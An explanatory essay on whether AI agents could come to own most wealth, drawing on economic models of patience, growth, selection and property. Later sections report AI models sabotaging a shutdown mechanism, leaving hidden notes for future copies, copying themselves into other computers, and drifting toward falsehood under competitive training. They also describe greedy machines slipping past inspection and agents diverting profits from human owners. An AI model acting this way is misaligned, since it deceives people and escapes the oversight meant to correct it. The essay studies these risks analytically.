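Suppose that AI agents start with 0.1% of all wealth (an invented figure), so people own 999 times as much. To own half, the agents need their wealth to grow 999-fold relative to people's. That takes about 230 years if AI wealth grows 3 percentage points a year faster than human wealth, and about 69 years if it grows 10 points faster. In the table, human wealth grows at 2% a year and AI wealth at 5%.

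| Years | AI share of wealth | Human wealth (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 100 | 2% | 7 |
| 200 | 29% | 55 |
| 230 | 50% | 99 |
| 300 | 89% | 403 |

For the first century, the agents would own so little that they would barely show up in the statistics. After three centuries, people would own only 11% of everything but would be 403 times richer than at the start. They could not buy 403 times as much, however, if land and energy had become much more expensive.

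The starting amounts affect only the timing. If the agents began with 1% instead of 0.1%, they would reach half 77 years sooner.

### The most patient owner

In a 1928 paper on saving, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that if people differed in patience, society would divide into two classes, with the thrifty living in bliss and everyone else at subsistence. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In his model, all households earn wages and receive the same return on capital. They differ only in impatience, measured by the lowest yearly return that would persuade them to put off consumption.

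Suppose one household needs a 2% return to be willing to save and another needs 5%. While capital earns 8%, both save. As capital accumulates, each extra machine adds less output and the return falls. Below 5%, the impatient household starts selling its capital to pay for things it wants now, while the patient one keeps buying. The economy stabilizes only when the return reaches 2%, when the impatient household would rather spend any capital it still has. In Becker's steady state, the most patient household therefore owns all the capital.

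Becker assumed that nobody can borrow against future wages. The impatient household can therefore run its wealth down to zero but no further, and it goes on consuming its wage. If it could borrow, it would promise its future wages to the patient household, and eventually nearly all its pay would go to interest. The ban on borrowing preserves the household's wage, but the wage may be too low to live on. In one version of Korinek's land model, the wage is a sixteenth of subsistence, so a household without capital starves even if it has no debts.

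Becker's result also depends on the falling return. If machines can build more machines without running short of anything, the return may stay high. In a standard model of saving, each household then spends a fixed percentage of its wealth each year, equal to its rate of impatience. Suppose that rate is 5% for the impatient household and 2% for the patient one. With a return of 8%, the impatient household's wealth grows at 3% a year and the patient one's at 6%. With a return of 4%, the impatient household's wealth shrinks by 1% a year, halving in 69 years, while the patient one's still grows at 2%. The gap in growth rates is 3 points in both cases, so their shares of total wealth change at the same speed, but at the higher return the impatient household still gets steadily richer.

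If AI agents are the patient owners, people might become richer while there is room to build and poorer once land or energy becomes scarce, even if their own habits stay the same.

Agents are likely to be more patient than people. People want to enjoy their wealth, and they grow old, stop work and divide what is left among their children. An agent does not age or eat. It needs electricity and repairs, but these are costs of earning its return, so r is already net of them. If it spends nothing else, its c is zero. If people earn the same return and live on 3% of their wealth a year, their wealth grows 3 percentage points a year more slowly than the agent's. They could keep up only by consuming nothing, which would defeat the purpose of owning the capital.

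Agents need not be patient, however. One that wants to finish a particular computation this year, or expects its developer to replace it soon, has good reason to spend now. The argument still holds if only some agents save heavily, because their savings will eventually make up most of the wealth that AI agents own.

### Whether the economy needs human buyers

A common objection is that AI agents cannot get rich if nobody can afford what they sell. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that somebody makes each product today because a person further down the supply chain wants it, so as long as people stay in control, growth should be limited by how fast their wants grow. Imas raises a related worry in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* and suggests that a public fund giving people a stake in capital would keep demand strong.

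Korinek answered that the buyers could all be machines. John von Neumann had already worked out the mathematics of a self-expanding economy in the 1930s. He looked for the mix of industries that lets the output of every good grow at the same rate, with each industry buying what the others produce.

In an invented example with two goods, robots and fuel, each robot works for one year, uses one unit of fuel and then wears out. In that year it can either build two new robots in a factory or produce six units of fuel at a power plant. The economy starts with 400 robots and 400 units of fuel.

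| | Robots in factories | Robots at power plants | Robots at year's end | Fuel at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 300 | 100 | 600 | 600 |
| Year 2 | 450 | 150 | 900 | 900 |
| Year 3 | 675 | 225 | 1,350 | 1,350 |

This economy grows by 50% a year, the fastest rate any mix can sustain. If 350 robots worked in factories in the first year, there would be 700 robots at the end of it but fuel for only 300.

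If a robot costs as much as three units of fuel, both industries earn 50% a year on what they spend. The power plants buy robots and the factories buy fuel, so all the output is sold even though no person consumes anything. If human owners took a fifth of the output each year for their own use, growth would drop from 50% to 20%.

Von Neumann included workers in his own model, but he treated their food as one more input and assumed that all income above bare necessities went back into production. He also assumed that natural resources never ran out, so his model cannot describe an economy that has reached Korinek's limit on land.

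*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the method to American data. It uses government tables of what 398 sectors buy from one another, adds the equipment each sector needs and how quickly it wears out, and assumes that free robots or AIs replace every worker. The resulting growth rate is a maximum because the paper also assumes that the economy reinvests everything. A revision in May 2026 made the robot and computing sectors more realistic and lowered the rates moderately. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews other growth models in which machines can replicate themselves.

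The objection holds for film studios and restaurant chains, which would lose their customers if people became poor. It also holds if AI is only a tool, because its owner ultimately wants something from it. It fails for AIs that own capital and want more compute for its own sake. The companies that sell to those AIs would grow while the restaurants closed.

### When automation pays for itself

A growing machine economy also needs financing. Part of the money for new machines now comes from wages, through pension funds and bank deposits, so automation that destroys wages could cut off some of its own funding. Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when this stops being a problem in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*.

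They treat AI as "artificial labour", which does people's work but can be owned and multiplied by investors like machines. Automation reaches "breakaway" when saving out of the income from capital and artificial labour covers all the investment needed for further automation. In the following invented example, workers save 10% of their income and the owners of capital and artificial labour save 40%.

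| | Before | After more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 98 |
| Wages | 60 | 38 |
| Income from capital and artificial labour | 40 | 60 |
| Workers' saving | 6 | 3.8 |
| Saving by owners of capital and artificial labour | 16 | 24 |
| Investment needed | 20 | 22 |

Before the change, the owners' saving falls 4 short of the investment needed, so automation depends on workers. Automation no longer depends on them afterwards, even though output has fallen. One of Edhan and Hellman's main results is that automation can bring breakaway closer even if it lowers output, because it moves income to those who finance it.

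Breakaway does not settle what happens to wages. More artificial labour reduces total labour income if it is a close substitute for human labour, and raises that income if it is a poor substitute. Average pay in the remaining jobs can also rise while the number of jobs falls.

Breakaway also doesn't require AI to own anything, since the condition is the same if people own all the artificial labour. But breakaway removes one reason for businesses to deal with ordinary savers. Edhan and Hellman find that an investor who plans ahead may begin to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still worth using, because the wages that fund them will shrink.

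### Trammell and Patel on inherited wealth

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, 2025), the best-known recent essay on who would own an automated economy, is about rich and poor people rather than people and AI. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. When the rich accumulated hammers, there were too few workers to use them, so each hammer earned less and each worker earned more. Robots that need no workers would end this effect, and capital's share of income would then rise towards 100%, from a historical range of 20% to 40%.

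Income inequality would level off if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and suffered no shocks to their wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest it would level off at a Gini coefficient of 0.95, compared with the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. They expect the rich to save more and earn higher returns, in which case inequality would keep growing. Nearly everything would eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most and invest for long-run growth.

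They give two reasons to doubt that small investors would earn the same returns. Much of the growth happens in young companies before the public can buy stock in them. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has already risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Companies go public to reach more investors, which is hardly worth the expense if a few people own nearly all the wealth. Breakaway would have the same effect.

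Many people also own no assets, or the wrong kind. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and the poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel expect a cheap house to gain little from automation, because most of its price reflects the building and being near other people. The price of a typical American house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The woman whose house tripled in rental value was therefore lucky that agents were bidding for land in her region.

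People can copy some of the advantages of an owner that never dies. A family trust can stop heirs from spending a fortune quickly, and a foundation can last for centuries. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel think this would hardly slow their growth, since returns in a fully automated economy would probably be many times higher. Heirs who spent their capital in such an economy could never recover, because they couldn't go back to work as they can today.

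### Objections to their forecast

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot but doubts that it will approach 100%. For capital to grow without limit, new machines must always earn enough to cover their loss of value and give savers the return they want. Rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so they lose value faster. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, it has to earn 33% a year, however much of it already exists. If it earns less, capital stops growing and labour keeps some share of income.

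Fast depreciation alone doesn't prevent capital owners from earning high returns. The robots in the von Neumann example lose all their value within a year, and their owners still make 50%. A shortage of land or energy is a more serious obstacle, as Economic Forces also notes. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5% of income, with little sign of growth, but they expect that share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. In that case, land would eventually replace machines as the most important thing to own.

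Wages would also stay important if customers kept preferring human-made content and human connection. The technology writer Ben Thompson expects they will, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. If labour permanently kept 30% of output, people would receive at least that much however little capital they owned, and could buy new shares with their pay. But the market for human-made content and human connection would shrink as AIs replaced people as owners of capital.

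In *Dos Capital*, a reply to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people in these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated. One such assumption is that humans will go on owning the capital. A reader of the original essay challenged it, arguing that AI systems are likely to own the capital and that the human share will fall to roughly zero. The essay's own logic supports this concern. If wealth goes to whoever saves most and commits most firmly to saving, and AI agents can own property, the heirs of today's billionaires may not end up with most of it.

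### A human economy beside an AI economy

Growiec and colleagues describe this outcome in the fourth of their five futures, the "dual" economy. Even if the AIs that own capital respect people's property, their share of all capital approaches 100%. The human economy continues with its own machines and workers, perhaps with AI tools, but is relatively stagnant. Inequality among people might rise at first and then fall.

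The prediction that the human share of capital will vanish rests on human thinking becoming a negligible part of all the thinking that production uses. It is not derived from how people and AI save, since the framework behind it deliberately leaves preferences open. But people can do little of the work and still own much of the capital, just as a landlord can get richer without working.

The conclusion does follow if the two economies stay separate and grow at different speeds. Suppose people own 99% of capital, the human economy grows at 3% a year and the AI economy at 20%. The agents would own half of all capital after 27 years. But if people could lease their machines to the AI economy at the market rate, both sides would earn the same return, and their shares of capital would change only because of differences in spending.

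People might earn a lot by leasing hardware to AI agents. Growiec and colleagues find that if AI can do all essential work, the share of income going to physical capital tends to one, while the share going to AI software tends to zero. Software is easy to copy, so hardware becomes the bottleneck. If people own the hardware, agents that own only their software would have little income to save. This resembles Korinek's case of machines that are free but have no money.

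The agents would then need another way to acquire their first capital. Growiec and colleagues mention that the AI share of income may soar temporarily before hardware becomes the bottleneck. Agents allowed to keep their earnings during that period could use them to buy hardware, so the ownership rules in those early years might have lasting effects.

### Old fortunes and new companies

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge describes other ways for agents to get started and compares people to the landed aristocracy just before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, and industrialists badly needed money for factories and canals. Yet within one or two centuries the aristocrats were minor figures at best. Factories were a new kind of capital that earned more than farmland and could grow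 much faster, so industrialists who started with far less overtook them.

The comparison supports his point about incumbents, but the industrialists were human, so the human share of wealth did not change when one of them became richer than a duke.

One reply is that people can buy shares in the new companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more generally that some people, though only a small fraction, would by default still own capital that earns a significant income after wages have gone. Millidge answers that it is hard to own a share of everything. Index funds hold established companies, while most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones. Nobody can buy into every start-up, even in Silicon Valley. The most successful young companies have also often needed little outside money, so their founders kept most of the gains.

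He also argues that some wealth would pass to AI agents even if people owned all the capital at first. To prevent this, the owners would have to charge each agent exactly what the capital was worth to it, and they could not know that amount. Suppose people lend to three AI-run companies at 10% interest. One can earn 10% with the money, another 15% and the third 40%. After paying interest, the third keeps 30 for every 100 it borrows and soon has capital of its own.

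How much of the gain the third company keeps depends on whether it has something the others cannot copy. If a thousand agents could run the same project equally well, they would compete for the loan until the interest rate approached 40%, and nearly all the gain would go to the human lenders. Such competition is more likely among agents than among human industrialists, because software is easier to copy than human talent. But an agent might keep a discovery secret or know more about its project than any lender does, and lenders cannot bid for an opportunity they do not know about.

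Millidge concludes that incumbents cannot keep their share of a growing economy unless they capture 100% of the gains. That is true in the very long run, but how fast their share shrinks depends heavily on how much of the gains they miss. If total wealth grows 10% a year and human wealth grows 9.9%, the human share halves only after the economy has doubled about 100 times. If human wealth grows 5% a year instead, the share halves about every two doublings.

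Energy use could grow 9,000-fold before it matched all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If wealth grew that much and people owned everything at the start, they would still own about 91% with the 1% leak. With the 50% leak, they would own about 1%, although their wealth would have grown about 95-fold. Millidge thinks incumbents probably get less than 50% of new value today. But that figure is weak evidence about how much AI agents would take from people, because it measures what new human entrepreneurs take from established owners.

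He expects human fortunes to grow quickly if their owners invest them well, and thinks nearly everyone might live in great abundance even as the human share falls towards zero. Whether people survive in the long run would depend on how fiercely AI systems compete and how much their demand for resources overlaps with people's.

### What equal returns would require

If people and agents earned the same returns, only the difference in their spending would change their shares of wealth. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that if AI does all the work, including starting companies, and everyone has roughly equally good AI advisers, then everyone earns the same return and today's relative fortunes stay fixed. That also requires everyone to spend the same fraction of their wealth.

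Equalising returns would take more than good advice. People would need to be able to buy into AI-run companies while those companies are still small and private. Small savers would have to pool their money cheaply, because assessing a company costs the same whether the investment is 1,000 or a billion. They would also have to take similar risks. An agent that can survive losing several investments can hold a volatile mix with a higher average return, but a family that needs the money for next year's rent cannot.

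The companies would also have to pay their owners, which an A-corp's manager has a reason to avoid. Agents that trade mainly with one another could move profits from human-owned companies to ones people don't own, for instance by overcharging the human-owned companies for computing.

Even when everyone earns the same return, large fortunes also grow much faster than small ones, because living costs take a smaller share of the return. Suppose shares earn 6% a year. The woman with the house has shares worth 300,000, which pay her 18,000. After buying the bare necessities, she can reinvest only 2,000, so her shares grow by 0.7% a year. An agent with the same 300,000 reinvests everything and grows by 6%, so its holding doubles relative to hers every 13 years. A person with 300 million and the same cost of living would spend only 0.02% of it each year and could keep pace with the agent almost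 indefinitely.

In that case, the human share of capital might hold up in the statistics, but a few families that spend hardly any of their wealth would own more and more of it. The woman's neighbour, who owns no shares, would gain nothing from equal returns.

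## Which agents market competition favours

An agent that reinvests all its income builds wealth faster than a family that has to buy food, and faster than agents that spend part of their income, including any that spend it on people. If that gap lasts, most AI wealth could end up with agents that want only more wealth, even if nobody set out to build them.

Economists began arguing about this kind of selection in the 1950s, when they wanted a reason to assume that firms maximise profit. Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, however they make their decisions and even if the profits came from luck. Milton Friedman added in 1953 that "natural selection" helps to justify treating firms as if they maximised profit. Alchian had claimed less, as Blume and Easley point out in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). A firm only has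 to do better than its actual rivals, just as someone can win a race "even if all the competitors loaf".

The firms that survive competition may not be the ones that serve their owners best. Blume and Easley describe work by Dutta and Radner (1999) on a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends. Such a firm keeps a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A firm that pays its owners less and keeps a larger reserve can last longer. An A-corp whose manager avoids paying dividends might have the same advantage, at its human owners' expense.

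### Accuracy and patience

The most precise results are about investors. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible outcome at every future date. If all traders are equally patient and some forecast correctly, Sandroni found that only those with correct forecasts keep any wealth in the long run. Blume and Easley allowed patience to differ too. In the simplest case, where the same odds apply every period and nobody changes their mind, each trader's prospects depend on a survival index:

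ln β − D

β is the weight a trader puts on consumption next period relative to consumption now, so a patient trader has a β close to 1. D is the relative entropy, which measures how far the trader's beliefs q are from the true probabilities p:

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and D is zero if the beliefs are exactly right. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's eventually has a negligible share of the wealth.

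Suppose two equally patient agents bet repeatedly on a fair coin. The first knows the coin is fair and puts half of its stake on heads and half on tails. The second believes heads has a 60% chance and puts 60% of its stake on heads and 40% on tails. The second agent's wealth relative to the first's is multiplied by 1.2 (60/50) after each head and by 0.8 (40/50) after each tail. One head and one tail give 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the mistaken agent loses about 4% of its relative wealth every two bets and half of it in about 34 bets. The formula gives the same answer, since D is 0.0204 and ln 2 / 0.0204 is 34. The payout odds make no difference because both agents face the same ones.

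Saving more can make up for bad judgement. If the accurate agent spends 5% of its wealth between bets and the mistaken one spends 2%, the mistaken agent gains about 3.1% per bet from saving more and loses about 2.0% through its error, so its wealth relative to the accurate agent's doubles every 65 bets. This extends Becker's result about patience to agents that also disagree about the future.

The index has no term for what a trader ultimately wants. An agent that spends 3% of its wealth on hospitals does exactly as well as one that spends 3% on fireworks, and both become poorer relative to one that spends nothing.

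Economists have since corrected parts of this theory. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gave a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's theorems about which traders vanish. Blume and Easley later showed that a trader can meet the known conditions for survival and still vanish. These corrections don't affect the coin example, which needs only arithmetic.

A more serious limitation is that real markets are incomplete. Nobody can insure against every event or sell a share in their future wages. Blume and Easley show that accurate traders can then lose their wealth. If optimists bid up the price of an asset, a trader who sees that it's overpriced may sensibly spend more now and save less, and gradually run out of wealth while the optimists keep saving. The result that markets favour accurate traders also depends on people's preferences and on how large the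 economy can grow. Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that it holds if there is a limit on what traders receive or on how strongly they dislike risk, but not much more generally. Competition among AI agents could therefore favour overconfident ones, at least for some time.

### From market shares to natural selection

Biologists describe a similar process with the replicator equation. It gives the rate at which a type's share of a population changes:

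dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its growth rate, and f̄ is the average growth rate of the population. A type gains share whenever it grows faster than average. If 1% of all AI wealth grows at 10% a year and the rest at 5%, the faster group gains only 0.05 percentage points of share in the first year. When it has half the wealth, it gains 1.25 points a year.

An agent's growth rate can also change as the mix of agents changes. An agent that profits from others' mistakes grows faster while most agents make those mistakes, and slower once it has driven them out. Blume and Easley's survey describes a model in which this kind of feedback lets inefficient firms drive out efficient ones, because prices shift as firms grow.

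Selection changes what agents are like only if agents differ, their copies or successors resemble them, and the differences affect how fast the agents grow. AI systems could meet all three conditions.

An exact copy of an AI agent inherits all its traits, including habits nobody noticed. Editing the copies introduces variety. A company might give one copy new instructions and train another on its sales records. When a developer trains a new model on an older model's output or on the same customers' feedback, the new model is likely to keep many of the traits that made the old one sell. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, AI could also pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for a beneficial mutation.

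Some agents multiply faster than others because they bring in more money. Developers run more copies of the models that customers pay for, and an agent that keeps its earnings could rent servers and copy itself.

### Why the winners might not spend on people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the pessimistic case in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He pointed out that art, humour and play may have survived in humans partly because they showed off a person's abilities. If future minds found more efficient ways to prove their abilities, competition would no longer favour these activities. The most competitive minds might do nothing but work, and might not be conscious.

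Hanson described a milder version in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagined an economy run by emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. Employers would make the most copies of the most productive people, and the supply of copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of running one. A copy that took long holidays would not earn enough to pay for its hardware. But these workers would still be recognisably human and might enjoy their lives.

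*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, applies the argument to AI as companies build it now. Hendrycks expects competition between companies, and between armed forces, to favour agents that take over human jobs, deceive others and gain power. "Selfish" here means that an agent's behaviour helps it spread, whatever it intends. Selection doesn't require an agent to see that it needs to survive and acquire resources to achieve almost any goal, as the philosopher Maarten Boudry notes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). Most warnings about powerful AI rely on the argument that an intelligent system will reason this way.

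Selection works against generous agents faster when they give away more. Suppose all AI agents earn 6% a year on their wealth. Agents that give 1% of their wealth to people every year start with 99% of all AI wealth, and agents that give nothing start with the rest. The ungenerous agents would own half of all AI wealth after about 485 years. If the generous agents gave away 5% a year instead, it would take about 95 years.

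In both cases the generous agents keep getting richer, so their gifts keep growing even as their share of wealth shrinks. But if land runs short and machines earn only enough to cover their upkeep, as in Korinek's model, even an agent that gives away only 1% a year gets steadily poorer. Bostrom's and Hanson's scenarios are closer to this situation, because in them any spending beyond bare necessities is eventually fatal.

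### Training models to win customers and votes

The best experimental evidence on how competition changes AI behaviour is about honesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real product descriptions, politicians' biographies and news articles. GPT-4o mini then simulated twenty customers, voters or readers with different personalities, who compared two versions of each message and chose one.

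El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict the audience's reasons. They then tested the models on new material and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content. In the paper's headline figures, one model's gains sometimes appear beside another's misbehaviour, so the table below shows both for the same model, using the second method.

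| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Falsehoods before training | Falsehoods after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also found that both models used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more in posts. The share of Qwen's campaign statements with populist rhetoric, for example, rose from 27% to 30%. Of the ten combinations of model and measure, only Llama's falsehoods on social media became less common. The increases occurred even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

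The changes are real but mostly small, and it isn't clear that competition caused all of them. With the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of misleading sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, while it won only 50.1% of comparisons. The extra misleading pitches brought almost no extra sales, so they may have been a side effect of the training. A comparison with an untrained model cannot distinguish such a side effect from the effect of competition.

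What the models learned worked on real people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons.

This experiment supports one step in Hendrycks's argument, that selecting for success can bring in traits nobody asked for. It doesn't test whether agents become more interested in resources, because the models had no money and could not copy themselves.

### If people do the selecting

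Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, doubt that even ruthless competition between companies would favour selfish AI. They think AI is more like a domestic animal than a wild one. People bred sheepdogs from the descendants of wolves by selecting against aggression towards humans, and developers similarly decide which models to build and copy. Developers want docile, obedient systems because customers do. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

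Domestication gives breeders what they want, which may be bad for other people. Breeders get rid of dogs that attack humans, but Human Progress notes that they also bred pit bulls and Rottweilers for aggression towards other animals. Hadfield and Koh suggest a commercial equivalent, in which a developer sells rival shops agents that are good at keeping prices high. Every shop would be satisfied with its agent, but shoppers would pay higher prices.

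*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. An AI owner that rents servers for its own copies fits the ecosystem scenario. Its customers still affect how much it earns, but no person decides whether it reproduces.

Boudry replied that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close this danger is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites reports of AI systems copying themselves without explicit prompting and breaking into other computers to do so. Such copying is not yet evolution, as they acknowledge, but it makes evolution outside human control possible.

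They also argue that breeding can go wrong because people can only judge a complex AI by how it behaves in tests. If an agent does something disastrous once in every million tasks, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has only a 1% chance of seeing it. If the agent then did a billion tasks for customers, it would cause about a thousand disasters.

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model this problem as a market. People own all the firms and electricity. Machines use electricity to make consumer goods and copies of themselves, and each machine's software determines how it divides its output between the two. A well-behaved machine makes one replacement and then produces goods for people. A copying error might create a machine that makes slightly more than one replacement.

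If buyers can read the software perfectly, they will pay nothing for copies of the faulty machine. Firms then have no reason to give it enough electricity to multiply, so it never spreads. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, faulty ones get as much electricity as the rest and multiply. Ely and Szentes prove that the same thing happens even if buyers can inspect machines very accurately but not perfectly. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make nothing but machines, so people consume nothing even though they own everything.

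The reason is that a slightly greedy machine is extremely hard to catch. Suppose that inspectors count a machine's copies with an error of up to 0.1 either way, and that the chance of an error falls steadily to zero as its size approaches 0.1. They will then catch a machine that averages 1.01 copies only 0.5% of the time. Even if they destroy all the copies whenever they catch it, it averages 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, surviving copies, so its numbers double about every 140 generations.

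This illustration also suggests that Ely and Szentes's result is less bleak than it sounds. If the largest possible error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, even the fastest-growing faulty machine would need about 14,000 generations to double. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, inspectors would catch the 1.01 machine 5% of the time and it would die out. Ely and Szentes rule out that case by assuming the probability of an error has no sudden jumps.

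Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests that rising costs could also stop machines from multiplying, and that people could offer them a wider range of contracts. The model also doesn't let people build a new machine from scratch. In its worst outcome, where machines and electricity are both worthless, someone would probably start again with simpler equipment.

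Competition between sellers may protect buyers even if every AI on sale is biased. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI systems built by drug companies. Each system favours treatments that help patients, but also favours its own company's drug. The scores below are invented. The first "average" column applies if each system favours its own company's drug, and the second if both favour drug A.

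| | True benefit | Company A's AI | Company B's AI | Average | Average if both favour A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Drug B | 8 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

When the biases point in different directions, they cancel out, and the average puts drug B ahead by the correct margin. Collina and colleagues prove that the doctor can then do about as well as with an unbiased system, provided she works out how well each system would serve her and uses the best. She doesn't have to average anything herself, because competition for her custom pushes companies to give useful advice.

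But this protection fails if every system has the same bias. Hendrycks claims that competition pushes all agents towards seeking resources for themselves. If so, no weighted average of the agents would remove that bias.

Human selection would be enough only if people decided which agents get copied, detected greed or dishonesty before it spread, and bore most of the harm from the agents they chose. The last condition matters because a buyer has little reason to reject an agent that harms only strangers. The first condition mostly holds today, but the evidence on the other two is much less reassuring.

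### Keeping a goal while growing

Selection acts on behaviour, so an agent that cares about people could in principle still compete by saving everything now and helping people later. It would grow as fast as a purely acquisitive agent because it would reinvest as much. After a century of growth at 6% a year, each would have 339 times its starting wealth. An agent that gave away 1% of its wealth every year would have only 39% as much.

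This fits the results about investors, whose survival doesn't depend on what they ultimately want the money for. But until it starts to give, the patient benefactor treats people exactly as the acquisitive agent does. The woman's neighbour, who has no job and owns nothing, cannot wait a century for food. If competition never eases, the benefactor may never be able to afford to give.

Its goal would also have to survive many rounds of copying and retraining. Software can check that a copy is exact, but an agent that never changes will probably fall behind. If each retraining had a 1% chance of destroying the agent's concern for people, only 37% of its lines of descent would still have it after 100 rounds. The lines that lost it would grow just as fast, so competition would not remove them. If the chance were 0.01% per round, 99% would still have it after 100 rounds.

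Hadfield and Koh cite some evidence that AI systems resist change. In tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and Anthropic's Claude tried to leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. But such resistance would protect greedy goals as well as kind ones and make mistakes harder for people to correct.

This route therefore works only if agents genuinely care about people from the start, can verify that their successors do too, and earn enough to begin helping while those people are still alive.

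### Suppressing the competition

Bostrom proposed ending unrestricted competition. He used the word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making authority at the top, which could be a government, an alliance or an AI. A singleton could change which agents thrive.

The authority could use taxes instead of bans. In the example where generous agents give away 1% of their wealth a year, an annual 1% tax on the wealth of agents that give nothing would remove their advantage. If only one country did this, agents might move elsewhere or fall behind foreign rivals, which is why Bostrom thought the authority would have to be global.

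Some leakage from the tax might be tolerable. If 0.1% of AI wealth escaped it and grew one percentage point a year faster than the rest, the untaxed wealth would take about 690 years to catch up. But if the untaxed agents were programs that spread to stolen servers and doubled every month relative to everyone else, they would catch up in about ten months. Müller and colleagues recommend central human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Control that strict seems about right if agents can multiply this quickly, but excessive if untaxed wealth grows only slightly faster than the rest.

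Regulators would also need to know which systems to control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose testing whether an AI system, together with the tools around it, can replicate, vary, pass on its traits and undergo selection. An ordinary safety test that measures only a model's capabilities might miss this.

The coalition would need a large enough lead to enforce its rules, and its members would have to resist breaking them, since any member that secretly let its own agents grow faster would gain on the others. The coalition itself would also have to care about people's welfare. The longer competition runs before the coalition forms, the more likely its strongest potential leaders are to be agents that won by spending nothing on anyone else.

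## Whether AI agents would respect human property

In the models so far, people lose wealth by selling it, spending it or earning less on it than agents do, but nobody takes it from them. Equilibrium analysis assumes that landowners can stop everyone else from using their land. Today courts and police make that roughly true. If agents became rich and capable enough to ignore the courts, or if AI systems did most of the work of the courts and police, human ownership might last only as long as agents chose to respect it.

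### An economy run by force

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes an economy in which strength replaces ownership. Everyone has a fixed rank in strength and can take anything a weaker party has without using up any resources. Each party can consume only a limited amount. A jungle equilibrium is an allocation in which nobody wants anything they are strong enough to take.

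To find one, let the strongest party take what it likes best, then the next strongest, and so on. Suppose a region has 100 units of electricity. One AI agent can use up to 60, a weaker agent can use up to 30, and a village weaker than both needs 10. Everyone gets enough. If the second agent then buys hardware that can use 50 units, it takes the remaining 40 and the village gets nothing.

Under standard assumptions, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this outcome is Pareto efficient, like that of a competitive market, so giving electricity back to the village would leave at least one agent worse off. Rubinstein calls the model a rhetorical exercise because he can use it to praise a system of robbery in the same terms that textbooks use for markets.

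The village had electricity at first only because the agents couldn't use any more. Without limits on consumption, the strongest party would take everything, and an agent that always wants more compute has no such limit. But the model leaves out the costs of fighting and the possibility of alliances, either of which might protect the weak. *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017) also finds that slightly weaker assumptions allow other equilibria, so strength doesn't always determine who gets what.

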